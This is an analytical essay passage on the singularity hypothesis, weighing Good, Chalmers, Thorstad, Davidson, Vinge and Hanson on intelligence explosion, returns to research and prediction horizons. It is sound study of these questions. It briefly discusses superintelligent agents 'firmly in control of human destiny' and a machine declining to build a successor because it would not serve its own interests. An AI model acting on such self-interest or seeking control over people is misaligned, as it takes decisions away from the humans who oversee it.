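The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and both seem right. The example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did. The example shows that returns were once high, which Hanson could accept.

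Chalmers himself raises a further difficulty about measurement. If his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on some other, such as the logarithm of the first. On a logarithmic scale, 10 per cent steps become equal additions, which are a shrinking percentage of a growing total. He therefore also states the argument without referring to intelligence. This version needs a self-amplifying ability *G*, such that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again, and an ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. *G* might be skill at programming and *H* skill at science. *G* and *H* need not be closely linked. If *H* reaches the desired level only when *G* has grown a thousandfold, steps of 10 per cent take 73 generations instead of 49.

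This version does not require a single scale of intelligence, but it makes the explosion a claim about particular abilities. For example, machines might become vastly better at programming but only slightly better at making peace.

### One cause, several curves

Good and Chalmers describe a process in which each machine builds a better one. How intelligence grows over time depends on how long each generation takes, which their arguments mostly leave open. Suppose every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the first takes a year, and a hundred times human intelligence counts as superintelligence.

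| Time for each generation | Superintelligence arrives | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the one before | after 9.9 years | rises without limit and blows up in year 10 |
| always one year | after 49 years | stays at 10% a year |
| 2% longer than the one before | after 82 years | falls from 10% to about 4% a year |

All three series satisfy Chalmers's third premise, because in each one superintelligence arrives within decades and is designed by machines, but only the first satisfies the fixed-date reading of "arbitrarily close to vertical". In the third, the growth rate falls throughout.

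Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without the separate speed explosion. He reserves "a very strict sense" of the word for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. Speed and intelligence can grow at very different rates. In his example combining the two explosions, each generation is twice as fast as its designer but only 10 per cent more intelligent, so after ten generations the machines think about a thousand times faster and are 2.6 times as intelligent.

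In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. He gives no number for "rapid". Davidson and colleagues also want the word "explosion" to imply fast progress, but they decline to choose an exact speed because they say any choice would be fairly arbitrary. Both works therefore define the cause reasonably well but leave the speed undefined.

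Machines could also overtake people without an intelligence explosion. In Sandberg's linear takeover model, machine intelligence rises in a straight line past a constant human level. If people stay at 100 while machines start at 0 and gain 1 unit a year, machines match people in year 100 and are 1.5 times as intelligent in year 150. Their percentage growth rate falls the whole time because they gain the same amount each year.

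People living through this might still call it an explosion. Sandberg, who takes the idea from Yudkowsky, assumes that apparent intelligence rises exponentially because people are bad at judging the intelligence of sub-human machines. If apparent intelligence is e^(*Y*/10) and machines match people in year 100, they seem less than 1 per cent as intelligent as people in year 50, 37 per cent in year 90, and 2.7 times as intelligent in year 110. Machines would seem to fail for half a century, then go from well below people to well above them in twenty years.

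Human engineers could make every improvement that leads to superintelligence, so its arrival would not prove that an intelligence explosion had taken place, even if it came as a shock.

### The hypothesis that Thorstad rejects

Thorstad has a more demanding idea in mind than Chalmers does. Following an earlier collection of essays on the subject, he holds that a singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He fills in the three parts as follows:

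- The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which rises because the agents repeatedly improve themselves.
- It grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, exponentially or even hyperbolically.
- Growth continues until a fundamental break in human history, when agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

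Thorstad's statement of the idea is one of the most careful, but it requires only that the agents become far more intelligent than people "quickly". He notes that exponential growth counts as accelerating only if acceleration means a rising slope. He also notes that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which nobody would call an explosion. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. He doesn't specify where between these two rates growth becomes quick enough.

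The definition shows that Thorstad and Chalmers could both be right. In the last row of the table above, machines design their way to superintelligence in 82 years at a falling growth rate. Chalmers's conclusion would then be true, but Thorstad could fairly say that the accelerating growth he doubted had never occurred.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence. That is a sensible starting point, though it is a much weaker objection to a version of the intelligence explosion that allows decades and a falling growth rate. The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than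 one in the 2000s. He argues that using machines as researchers does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up enormously and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The fifth is that abilities seem to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind them. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

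These are good reasons not to assume an explosion. Whether they are good reasons to expect none depends on how fast discoveries get harder to make compared with how fast the capacity for research grows. Nobody disputes that discoveries get harder. But in Good's process, each more intelligent machine adds to the capacity for further research, whereas in ordinary research a new drug does not go on to discover other drugs.

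### How much harder the next improvement may be

Yudkowsky treats Good's claim as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Hanson's example of an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, over and over, shows what the answer depends on.

If the job always takes the same amount of thought, an engineer that is twice as smart finishes in half the time. Its growth rate is then proportional to its intelligence, so it follows the hyperbola in the earlier tables and reaches infinity at a finite date. If the job takes twice as much thought whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If it takes more than twice as much, growth is slower than exponential. Hanson's objection that the job gets harder is therefore correct but incomplete, because the job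 must get harder fast enough to keep growth from reaching infinity at a finite date.

Researchers usually express this with a number *r*, the returns to research. Let *E* be all the research done so far, and let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Both start at 1. If each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *S*, then

*S* = *E*^*r*

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many of them, so the research done per year is proportional to *S*:

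*E*′ = *kS* = *kE*^*r*

where *k* is a constant. Since *S* rises by *r* per cent for every 1 per cent added to *E*, its growth rate is *r* times the growth rate of *E*, which gives

*S*′ = *rkS*^(2 − 1/*r*)

This is the simple growth law from earlier in the report, with *ε* equal to 1 − 1/*r*. Growth is faster than exponential when *r* is above 1, exponential when *r* is 1, and slower when *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

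| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings take | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | 17,900 years | never |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 25 years | never |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | year 9.2 |
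| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | 2.52 years | year 2.54 |

"Slower" here means the growth rate falls. When *r* is 0.8, software efficiency still increases by more units each year than the year before, because it eventually rises with the fourth power of time.

In every row, each doubling needs more research than the one before, even where the formula reaches infinity within three years. (The hyperbola in the earlier tables, with *ε* equal to 1, is the extreme case in which a given percentage improvement never gets harder.) So falling research productivity counts against an explosion only if the effort needed rises by more than a factor of two with each doubling.

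Thorstad's best-documented example falls well short of that. He reports that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Capacity doubled about five times for every doubling of research, which makes *r* about 5. Davidson and colleagues get the same figure for computing power per dollar. This record would have implied an explosion if the chips had been able to do the research themselves.

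The difference between effort per doubling and effort per unit also affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. If the system supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and recalcitrance that falls in inverse proportion to intelligence gives hyperbolic growth. Bostrom suggested such a fall because computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort.

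Thorstad rightly objects that the effort was not constant, but his conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware rose does not follow. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but the last doubling added between one and two million times as much capacity as the first, so effort per unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 50,000.

Thorstad's fifth reason would still support his conclusion if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. He cites results from chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where exponential increases in computing power brought steady gains at best. This pattern partly reflects the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of about ten to one anywhere on the scale, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

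Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to produce a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has produced a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. Its growth doesn't prove that an explosion is happening, though, because the number of chips, the amount of money and the number of researchers were all growing at the same time. The same systems improve more linearly on other scales.

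The feedback depends mainly on how much research the machines get done, and not much on either scale. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, the loop runs at full strength, even if they gain few points on a test. The loop is weaker if they mostly duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiments.

Bottlenecks are therefore the strongest of Thorstad's objections. Suppose a tenth of AI research consists of waiting for experiments that nothing can shorten. Even infinitely fast thinkers could then do only ten times as much research per year as before. Once research per year stops rising, the growth rate of software falls, whether *r* is 0.8 or 5. An explosion is possible only if the machines remove each bottleneck as they meet it, and past values of *r* can't show that they will. Those values also come from a period when the number of chips available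 for experiments grew every year, while a pure software explosion would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist.

### Three loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the first, AI writes better AI software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and mines needed to make them. They expect AI to take over these jobs in that order, because software work is entirely virtual, whereas chip designers rely on know-how that passes from master to apprentice, and building factories requires good robots.

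The loops combine into three types of intelligence explosion. The percentages are the authors' rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the relevant work.

| Type | What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates | Longest delay | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | 50% | months, to train a new AI | 12 orders of magnitude |
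| AI-technology | software and chip design | 75% | many months, to make the new chips | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | software, chip design and chip production | 90% | years, to build factories | 23 orders of magnitude |

The figure for software rests on thin evidence. The research institute Epoch has estimated that doubling research inputs yields between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency, depending on the area of AI. In an earlier paper, Davidson and a colleague made various adjustments and settled on an *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table of returns above uses these values, and ten doublings take 17,900 years at the low end of the range and two and a half years at the high end. An estimate this uncertain shows little more than that acceleration is possible, which is roughly what the figure of 50 per cent means.

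The full-stack figure has a simpler basis. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the returns are about 1 before anyone improves the design. Any improvement takes them above 1 unless raw materials become scarce faster than inventors find ways around the shortage, and historically inventors have more than kept up. The argument is fairly convincing, but it applies to the slowest of the three types of explosion. A full-stack explosion could still happen if a software explosion failed.

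All these percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the authors think the real chances are lower.

The last column measures effective compute, or computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. The authors estimate that the first human-level AI might need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude for software, and they guess that another seven might be possible beyond the efficiency of the brain. (Their summary puts the software total at thirteen.) Chip design might add six, up to a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chip production might add five using energy captured on Earth, and another nine if people could collect the Sun's entire energy output.

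Twelve orders of magnitude is a trillionfold increase in effective compute. Recent jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models, each took about a thousandfold increase, so a trillionfold increase would produce about four such jumps. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so the whole software explosion would deliver about twelve years of progress at the ordinary pace. That amount is finite, though it might be enough to change the world.

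It is harder to say how fast this would happen. If *r* stayed at 1.2, growth would be a hundred times faster at the end of those twelve orders of magnitude than at the beginning. If the first doubling took a year, the software would reach its limit after about nine years, a month before the formula becomes infinite. In reality, returns would presumably fall as the software approached its limit.

Davidson and colleagues use a different argument and also reach a hundredfold speed-up, as the fastest pace that seems conceivable. Effective compute would then double about every day, and a trillionfold increase would take about forty days. They cite as evidence that developers can test some changes to a trained model within a day, and that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double about that fast. They admit that fruit-fly brains cannot run arbitrary software.

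They do not expect superintelligence to arrive within minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom thought possible in 2014, because training a new model takes about three months and chips are scarce. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, a finite-time singularity is impossible, however high the returns. They find several slower courses plausible. In one, a software explosion stalls after three orders of magnitude, equivalent to a single GPT-sized jump, and further progress requires more chips and factories. In another, software alone never produces an explosion, and a full-stack explosion starts at the pace of the early 2020s and accelerates over years.

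### A burst of speed is not yet an explosion

When AI first takes over research, progress should speed up even if returns are poor, because there are suddenly many more researchers. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this initial speed-up from any acceleration that follows.

Suppose that software efficiency doubles once a year while people do the research, and that automating the research suddenly makes progress ten times faster. With *r* at 0.8, the first doubling takes about five weeks and each later one takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. Progress slows to its old pace after about thirteen doublings. By then, less than five years have passed and software is about 10,000 times more efficient, whereas people alone would have managed about five doublings.

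With *r* at 1.2 and no initial speed-up, growth accelerates from the first day, but ten doublings take more than six years. They take two and a half years in the case where growth keeps slowing down. Someone who saw only the first few years would probably mistake the slowing case for the explosion. Davidson and colleagues would call both cases explosions, since they require fast progress but not acceleration. Thorstad's definition would exclude the slowing case unless only the slope has to rise.

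This also limits what a laboratory can learn from its own records. If its pace doubles in the year when AI systems take over most of the programming, the doubling doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, because any value of *r* would produce it. Evidence that *r* is above 1 would have to come from a later period, when AI already does nearly all the research, the stock of chips is roughly constant, and each doubling still takes less time than the one before. A laboratory that buys more chips every year cannot easily separate the effect of better researchers from that of more equipment.

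### From better machines to a different world

Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will exist. Thorstad's hypothesis adds a break in human history, and More's point about the slowness of people and organisations applies to that addition even if machine intelligence advances rapidly. More thought the speed of change in the world would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and that one or a few would hardly affect the growth of the whole economy.

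In a related argument, Hanson said that smarter workers or faster computers make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output but leaves its growth rate unchanged. He accepted that a larger economy might also grow faster, but argued that this effect, if it exists, had been present for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect a sudden change now.

The full-stack explosion is the best answer to both of them because it includes the slow parts of the economy. Robots that build factories don't need to wait for human builders, and what they produce goes into making more robots, so output can grow at a rising rate. But this type of explosion also has the longest delays. A software explosion could be over in months and leave most factories, laws and habits unchanged, at least for a while. More's view of the world might then hold even in the year that Good's prediction about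 machines came true.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a decision by people or machines not to continue the process. People may choose not to build AI+, or may forbid it. A machine more intelligent than any person may also decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it sees that an even more intelligent machine would not serve its interests. A single machine that badly wanted successors could restart the process, but only if it came first, since other machines might otherwise be able to stop it.

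## The singularity as an event horizon

Chalmers's argument ends once superintelligence exists. On the event-horizon account, people today cannot predict or understand what such minds would do after that point. This is a claim about knowledge, so it does not require progress to be fast. Someone who knows the formula for a hyperbola can predict its course however steep it becomes. Change could also be impossible to understand without being fast in economic terms. In a 1998 email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". No novelist could set a story in that world, but an economist might notice only a modest rise in output.

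### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge presented the idea in 1993 partly as news from his own trade. Science-fiction writers who try to work out what technology will do had once placed their wildest futures millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". The argument behind the wall has four steps, of which Vinge left the middle two largely implicit:

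1. Minds greater than human will drive events.
2. To predict those events, people would have to model the minds behind them.
3. People cannot model minds much greater than their own.
4. So people cannot predict what will happen once such minds exist.

Vinge expected events to move fast, but in his account they become unpredictable because the minds driving them differ in quality from human ones. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a different quality "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

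In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) allowed for a slow singularity as well as a fast one. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, while a "soft takeoff" would take years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. He offered a mathematical analogy, which does not require anything to become infinite, and one from physics, in which a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

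"Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall, and the 1993 paper had already made predictions about what lay beyond the wall. Vinge predicted that superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought that human ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they presuppose separate and unchanging minds. If any of these forecasts is worth making, the wall is not completely opaque.

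### The black hole

A black hole has an event horizon and a singularity. The event horizon is the boundary of a region that nothing can escape, not even light. Einstein's equations work at the horizon, but at the singularity, in the centre, they give an infinite curvature of space and time and the theory breaks down.

An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed the horizon. The black hole in the middle of our galaxy has about four million times the mass of the Sun. At its horizon, the difference between the pull on her head and the pull on her feet would be about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. (A black hole of ten solar masses would tear her apart before she reached the horizon.)

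"Event horizon" is therefore a poor name for Vinge's claim. The horizon stops outsiders from observing what happens inside, but physicists can still calculate what will happen to the astronaut until she gets close to the centre. Nobody can observe the future anyway, so a barrier to observation would be nothing new. Vinge claimed that prediction also breaks down, which in a black hole happens at the singularity. His 1983 comparison with the centre of a black hole fits that claim, although his word for it, "impenetrable", suits the horizon better.

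The event horizon fits better in one respect, since people might pass the limit of prediction without noticing. Altman's 2025 statement that people are past the event horizon could be true even if daily life still seemed ordinary, but if the analogy holds, nobody could confirm it by looking around.

Vinge's 1993 paper does not use the phrase "event horizon" or mention black holes, though some introductions to the subject credit the phrase to it. By 1998, Sandberg was using "prediction horizon" for the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. Vinge replied that this was part of what he had wanted to convey with a metaphor from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He had in mind a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

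Michael Lorrey, another contributor to the email discussion, wrote in September 1998 of the "event horizon of the 'singularity'", though others may have used the term "event horizon" earlier. He used it to argue that nobody would ever reach the singularity. Vinge preferred the word "singularity" and defended it in his reply to Lorrey. Kurzweil used "event horizon" in his 2005 book, and Yudkowsky made it the name of a school of thought in 2007.

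### Unpredicted, unpredictable and incomprehensible

"Unknowable" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the everyday remark that the future is uncertain:

- **Unpredicted:** nobody has in fact made a good forecast of what will happen.
- **Unpredictable by present humans:** nobody alive today could make one, however well they used what people now know.
- **Incomprehensible in principle:** no unaided human could understand what happens, even while watching it and with a patient teacher.

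Good long-term forecasts have been lacking for most of history. Sandberg points out that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. Nobody in 1900 gave a good description of the year 2000, so if a lack of good forecasts were enough to make a singularity, the twentieth century would have contained one.

Understanding something and predicting it are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. People understand how a coin toss works but can't predict the result. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program can't follow its reasoning, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. To predict each of its moves, the beginner would have to play as well as the program does. Vinge's argument overlooks this difference between predicting a result and predicting each step. People may be unable to model a greater mind in detail, but they can still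 predict some results of what it does.

Hal Finney, a contributor to the email discussion, made a similar point using the common comparison that humans will be to superhuman minds as insects are to humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. Insects don't understand what people are thinking, but their instincts still "predict" human behaviour well enough for many purposes. Finney concluded that people might predict simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

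The butterfly comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because simple predictions may hold for a long time and then fail when they matter most. A butterfly cannot tell by instinct that somebody is about to build a car park on its meadow.

### Wall or fog

The fullest argument about unknowability took place that same year. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and a two-week email discussion followed (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but this time the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

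Bostrom doubted that superintelligence and very rapid progress would make the future unpredictable. He suggested that people could predict a good deal from the values of the superintelligences. Their creators will influence those values, and very advanced technology will let them shape the world to fit. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives, and work out what kind of world each would lead to. If several independent superintelligences compete, ordinary economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

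This method needs more knowledge than it may seem to. Bostrom assumed that the machine's creators make no serious mistake and give it the values they intended. He admitted that even someone who knew those values might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them, or to imagine living in the result. But the method still narrows the future to a short list of possible worlds, which would be impossible if we could predict nothing beyond the singularity.

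He added that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not tell what any present action would lead to. This is a problem for Vinge, who asked in his 1993 paper whether people can guide events so that they survive. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche that people will set off and might be able to nudge, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. To choose a nudge, people need some idea of where it would lead. The argument doesn't prove that the future is predictable, since an unwelcome claim can be true.

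Nielsen approached the question through what superhuman minds will be unable to do. He gave examples from physics and computer science:

- If anyone could send signals faster than light, they could also send messages into their own past, so physicists think it very likely that nobody can.
- In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.
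- In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies an enormous logic circuit, and the task is to find its output. A few hundred symbols can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists have proved that no conventional program solves the circuit problem efficiently in all cases. Nielsen said that the proof also covers quantum computers, but the result for quantum computers is widely believed, not proved. His general point doesn't depend on this example, because the ban on copying quantum states shows that people can discover new limits on future technology from existing theories, without knowing what the technology will be.

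Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be within reach, but he thought Nielsen had given good counterexamples. Still, the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state implies almost nothing about how anyone will live. Nielsen was unsure whether people could say much about future politics and economics, which they can barely forecast now.

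Nielsen also defined an event as predictable if people need not give every possible outcome the same probability. For example, before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this definition, a total wall would mean that every outcome after the singularity is equally probable.

If we are totally ignorant of the future, the odds we give to humanity's survival depend on how we list the outcomes. If the list is "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", the odds are even. If we divide survival into ten kinds, they become ten to one in favour of survival. Total unpredictability therefore has no definite meaning here until somebody chooses how to divide the outcomes, and the facts do not settle that choice. The slope of an ability that people can only rank also depends on a choice that the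 facts do not settle.

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand their successors to goldfish. Hanson objected that this ranks all minds on one scale, where none can understand a mind much higher up. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they have general languages as well as sciences that describe many possible kinds of mind. Groups of people already understand and manage things too complicated for any one of them. Hanson therefore thought that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon, though he accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog.

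This is a strong reply to the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible in principle, but a weaker one to the claim that people today cannot predict them. Many students now understand relativity, though hardly anybody in 1850 could have predicted it. An explanation may also come too late to be useful, as it would if people needed a century to follow a plan that superhuman minds carried out in a week.

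Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a fairly human decision-maker at the top and extraordinarily good intuition underneath. People could imagine such a mind by extrapolating from their own. He also wrote that speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

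So Vinge fell back on the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But nine days later, in the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Both reactions are fair, because the milder claim is much easier to believe but leaves open how much less understandable progress must become to count as a singularity.

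### A horizon that moves

The limit of prediction depends on the observer, so it is more like the horizon at sea than a black hole's event horizon, which is in the same place for everyone outside it. The horizon at sea is about five kilometres away for someone standing on the beach and 36 kilometres away for someone on a tower a hundred metres high. It also recedes as an observer sails toward it, so no one can reach it.

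Lorrey described the singularity as the horizon of any person's vision of the future. Faster technological change brings the horizon closer, but people who become more intelligent along the way can see further, which pushes it back. He concluded that nobody will ever reach the singularity because it is always in the future. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and has an "ever-elusive position". He thought the future was already about as confusing as it could get for most people.

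Suppose that a forecaster can make good forecasts 20 years ahead today. The horizon is then 20 years away, and its later position depends on how this foresight changes:

| Years from now | Horizon if foresight stays at 20 years | Horizon if foresight halves every ten years | Horizon if foresight shrinks by six months a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 20 | year 20 | year 20 |
| 10 | year 30 | year 20 | year 25 |
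| 20 | year 40 | year 25 | year 30 |
| 30 | year 50 | year 32.5 | year 35 |
| 40 | year 60 | year 41.25 | year 40 |

If foresight stays constant, the forecaster never gets closer to the horizon. If foresight halves every ten years, the horizon is only about a week away after a century, but the forecaster still never reaches it. The forecaster reaches the horizon only in the last column, in year 40, when foresight falls to zero.

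The difference between the eventual and fixed-date readings matters here too. For the horizon to have a date that anyone could reach, foresight would have to run out completely, so that nobody could predict even the next minute. That might happen for a narrow question, such as which joke will be popular next, but for everything at once it is about as hard to believe as infinite output. Even then, the date would depend on the forecaster, the question and how accurate a forecast has to be to count as good. For example, an engineer may be able to forecast chip design further ahead than a historian can, but politics less far ahead.

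A contributor who signed as den Otter replied to Lorrey that the singularity would have a fixed date if people defined it as the emergence of superintelligence. This works as well as the definition of superintelligence does, but it abandons the idea of a horizon, because the date would not depend on how much of what followed people had predicted.

Vinge agreed with Lorrey that someone who became more than human would see a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. The word "horizon" also suggests that the same observer keeps approaching it. An embryo grows into a child, he wrote, but changes so much that it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo that has seen past its old horizon. If he is right, the observer who understands the new world may not be the same one who failed to predict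 it.

That is a good reason to measure the horizon from the position of people who stay as they are, but doing so still does not give a single date, because ordinary people keep learning too. By 2040 they may be able to predict things about 2060 that nobody can predict now.

### Unpredictability without growth

Unpredictability also needs neither superhuman minds nor rapid growth. Kay Hamacher made this point with a model of prices, which Sandberg describes. Hamacher thought that the growth equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were too coarse, because they left out competition, coordination problems and the way people allocate resources. He used what economists call a cobweb model, in which a market repeats two steps:

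1. Producers bring a quantity *q* to market, and demand sets the price: *p* = *D*(*q*), where *D* is the demand curve.
2. Producers look at that price and use the supply curve to decide how much to bring next time.

A high price this year may lead farmers to raise too many pigs, which makes the price fall next year, and they then raise too few. Depending on the supply and demand curves, the market settles down, cycles forever or becomes chaotic. In a chaotic market, a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

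A simple case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that quantities and prices run from 0 to 1, and that a quantity *q* sells at a price of 1 − *q*. Producers respond to a price *p* by bringing 4*p*(1 − *p*) to market next time, so they produce most when the price is 0.5. Two forecasters agree on these rules, but one thinks the market starts at 0.300 and the other at 0.301.

| Round | Quantity from a start of 0.300 | Quantity from a start of 0.301 |
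|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The error roughly doubles each round, on average, so measuring the starting quantity a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten rounds of useful forecasts. The quantity never goes above 1, so nothing in this market grows in the long run. The market is unpredictable, yet anyone can understand its rules, which fit on one line.

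According to Sandberg, Hamacher also changed the model's parameters to simulate one technology replacing another, and prediction horizons became more likely. Technological change could then make the future harder to predict even if output grew slowly and people remained the most intelligent beings.

Forecasters can know some things about what lies beyond this horizon too. They can't forecast the quantity in round 50, but it will certainly lie between 0 and 1, and over many rounds it will almost certainly average about 0.5. The horizon also moves, because each round gives forecasters a new measurement to start from. After a thousand rounds, they could still forecast only a few rounds ahead.

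Sandberg concludes that historical growth data probably cannot support or refute claims about a prediction horizon. Records of past forecasts would be better evidence. If forecasts of the same kind, made the same number of years ahead, became less accurate each decade, that would show the horizon moving closer, regardless of how output or computing power had changed.

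## Definitions that set a threshold

If the singularity is a matter of degree, it has no date until someone sets a threshold. Even if forecasts became steadily less accurate, for example, someone would have to say how inaccurate they had to become. The usual solution is to choose a number, as several researchers have done for the speed of change. None of their numbers requires change to become infinitely fast.

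### World output

The best-known threshold comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, and asks whether it will occur by 2100. In his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he compares this with growth of about 3 per cent a year since 1900.

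Statistical agencies already estimate world output every year, so anyone could check whether growth had passed the threshold. But a recovery from a disaster might pass it too. If world output fell from 100 to 70 and then recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 per cent that year, and nobody would call that a singularity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, which in this example means exceeding 130.

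Under either wording, a single year is enough, which makes the threshold easier to pass than it sounds. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. This seems to contradict a forecast of explosive growth. But 79 years at 2 per cent and one year at 30 per cent average only 2.3 per cent. It would take about ten years at 30 per cent to push the average above 5. (Nobody asked the experts about explosive growth directly.)

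Davidson takes 30 per cent growth seriously mainly because AI could restart Kremer's feedback. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, extra output could pay for more AI systems instead of supporting more people. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

He also points to historical estimates in which the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Extending the trend suggests 30 per cent within a few decades. But the first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been quicker by the same factor, growth would have reached 30 per cent in the 1940s, and it did not.

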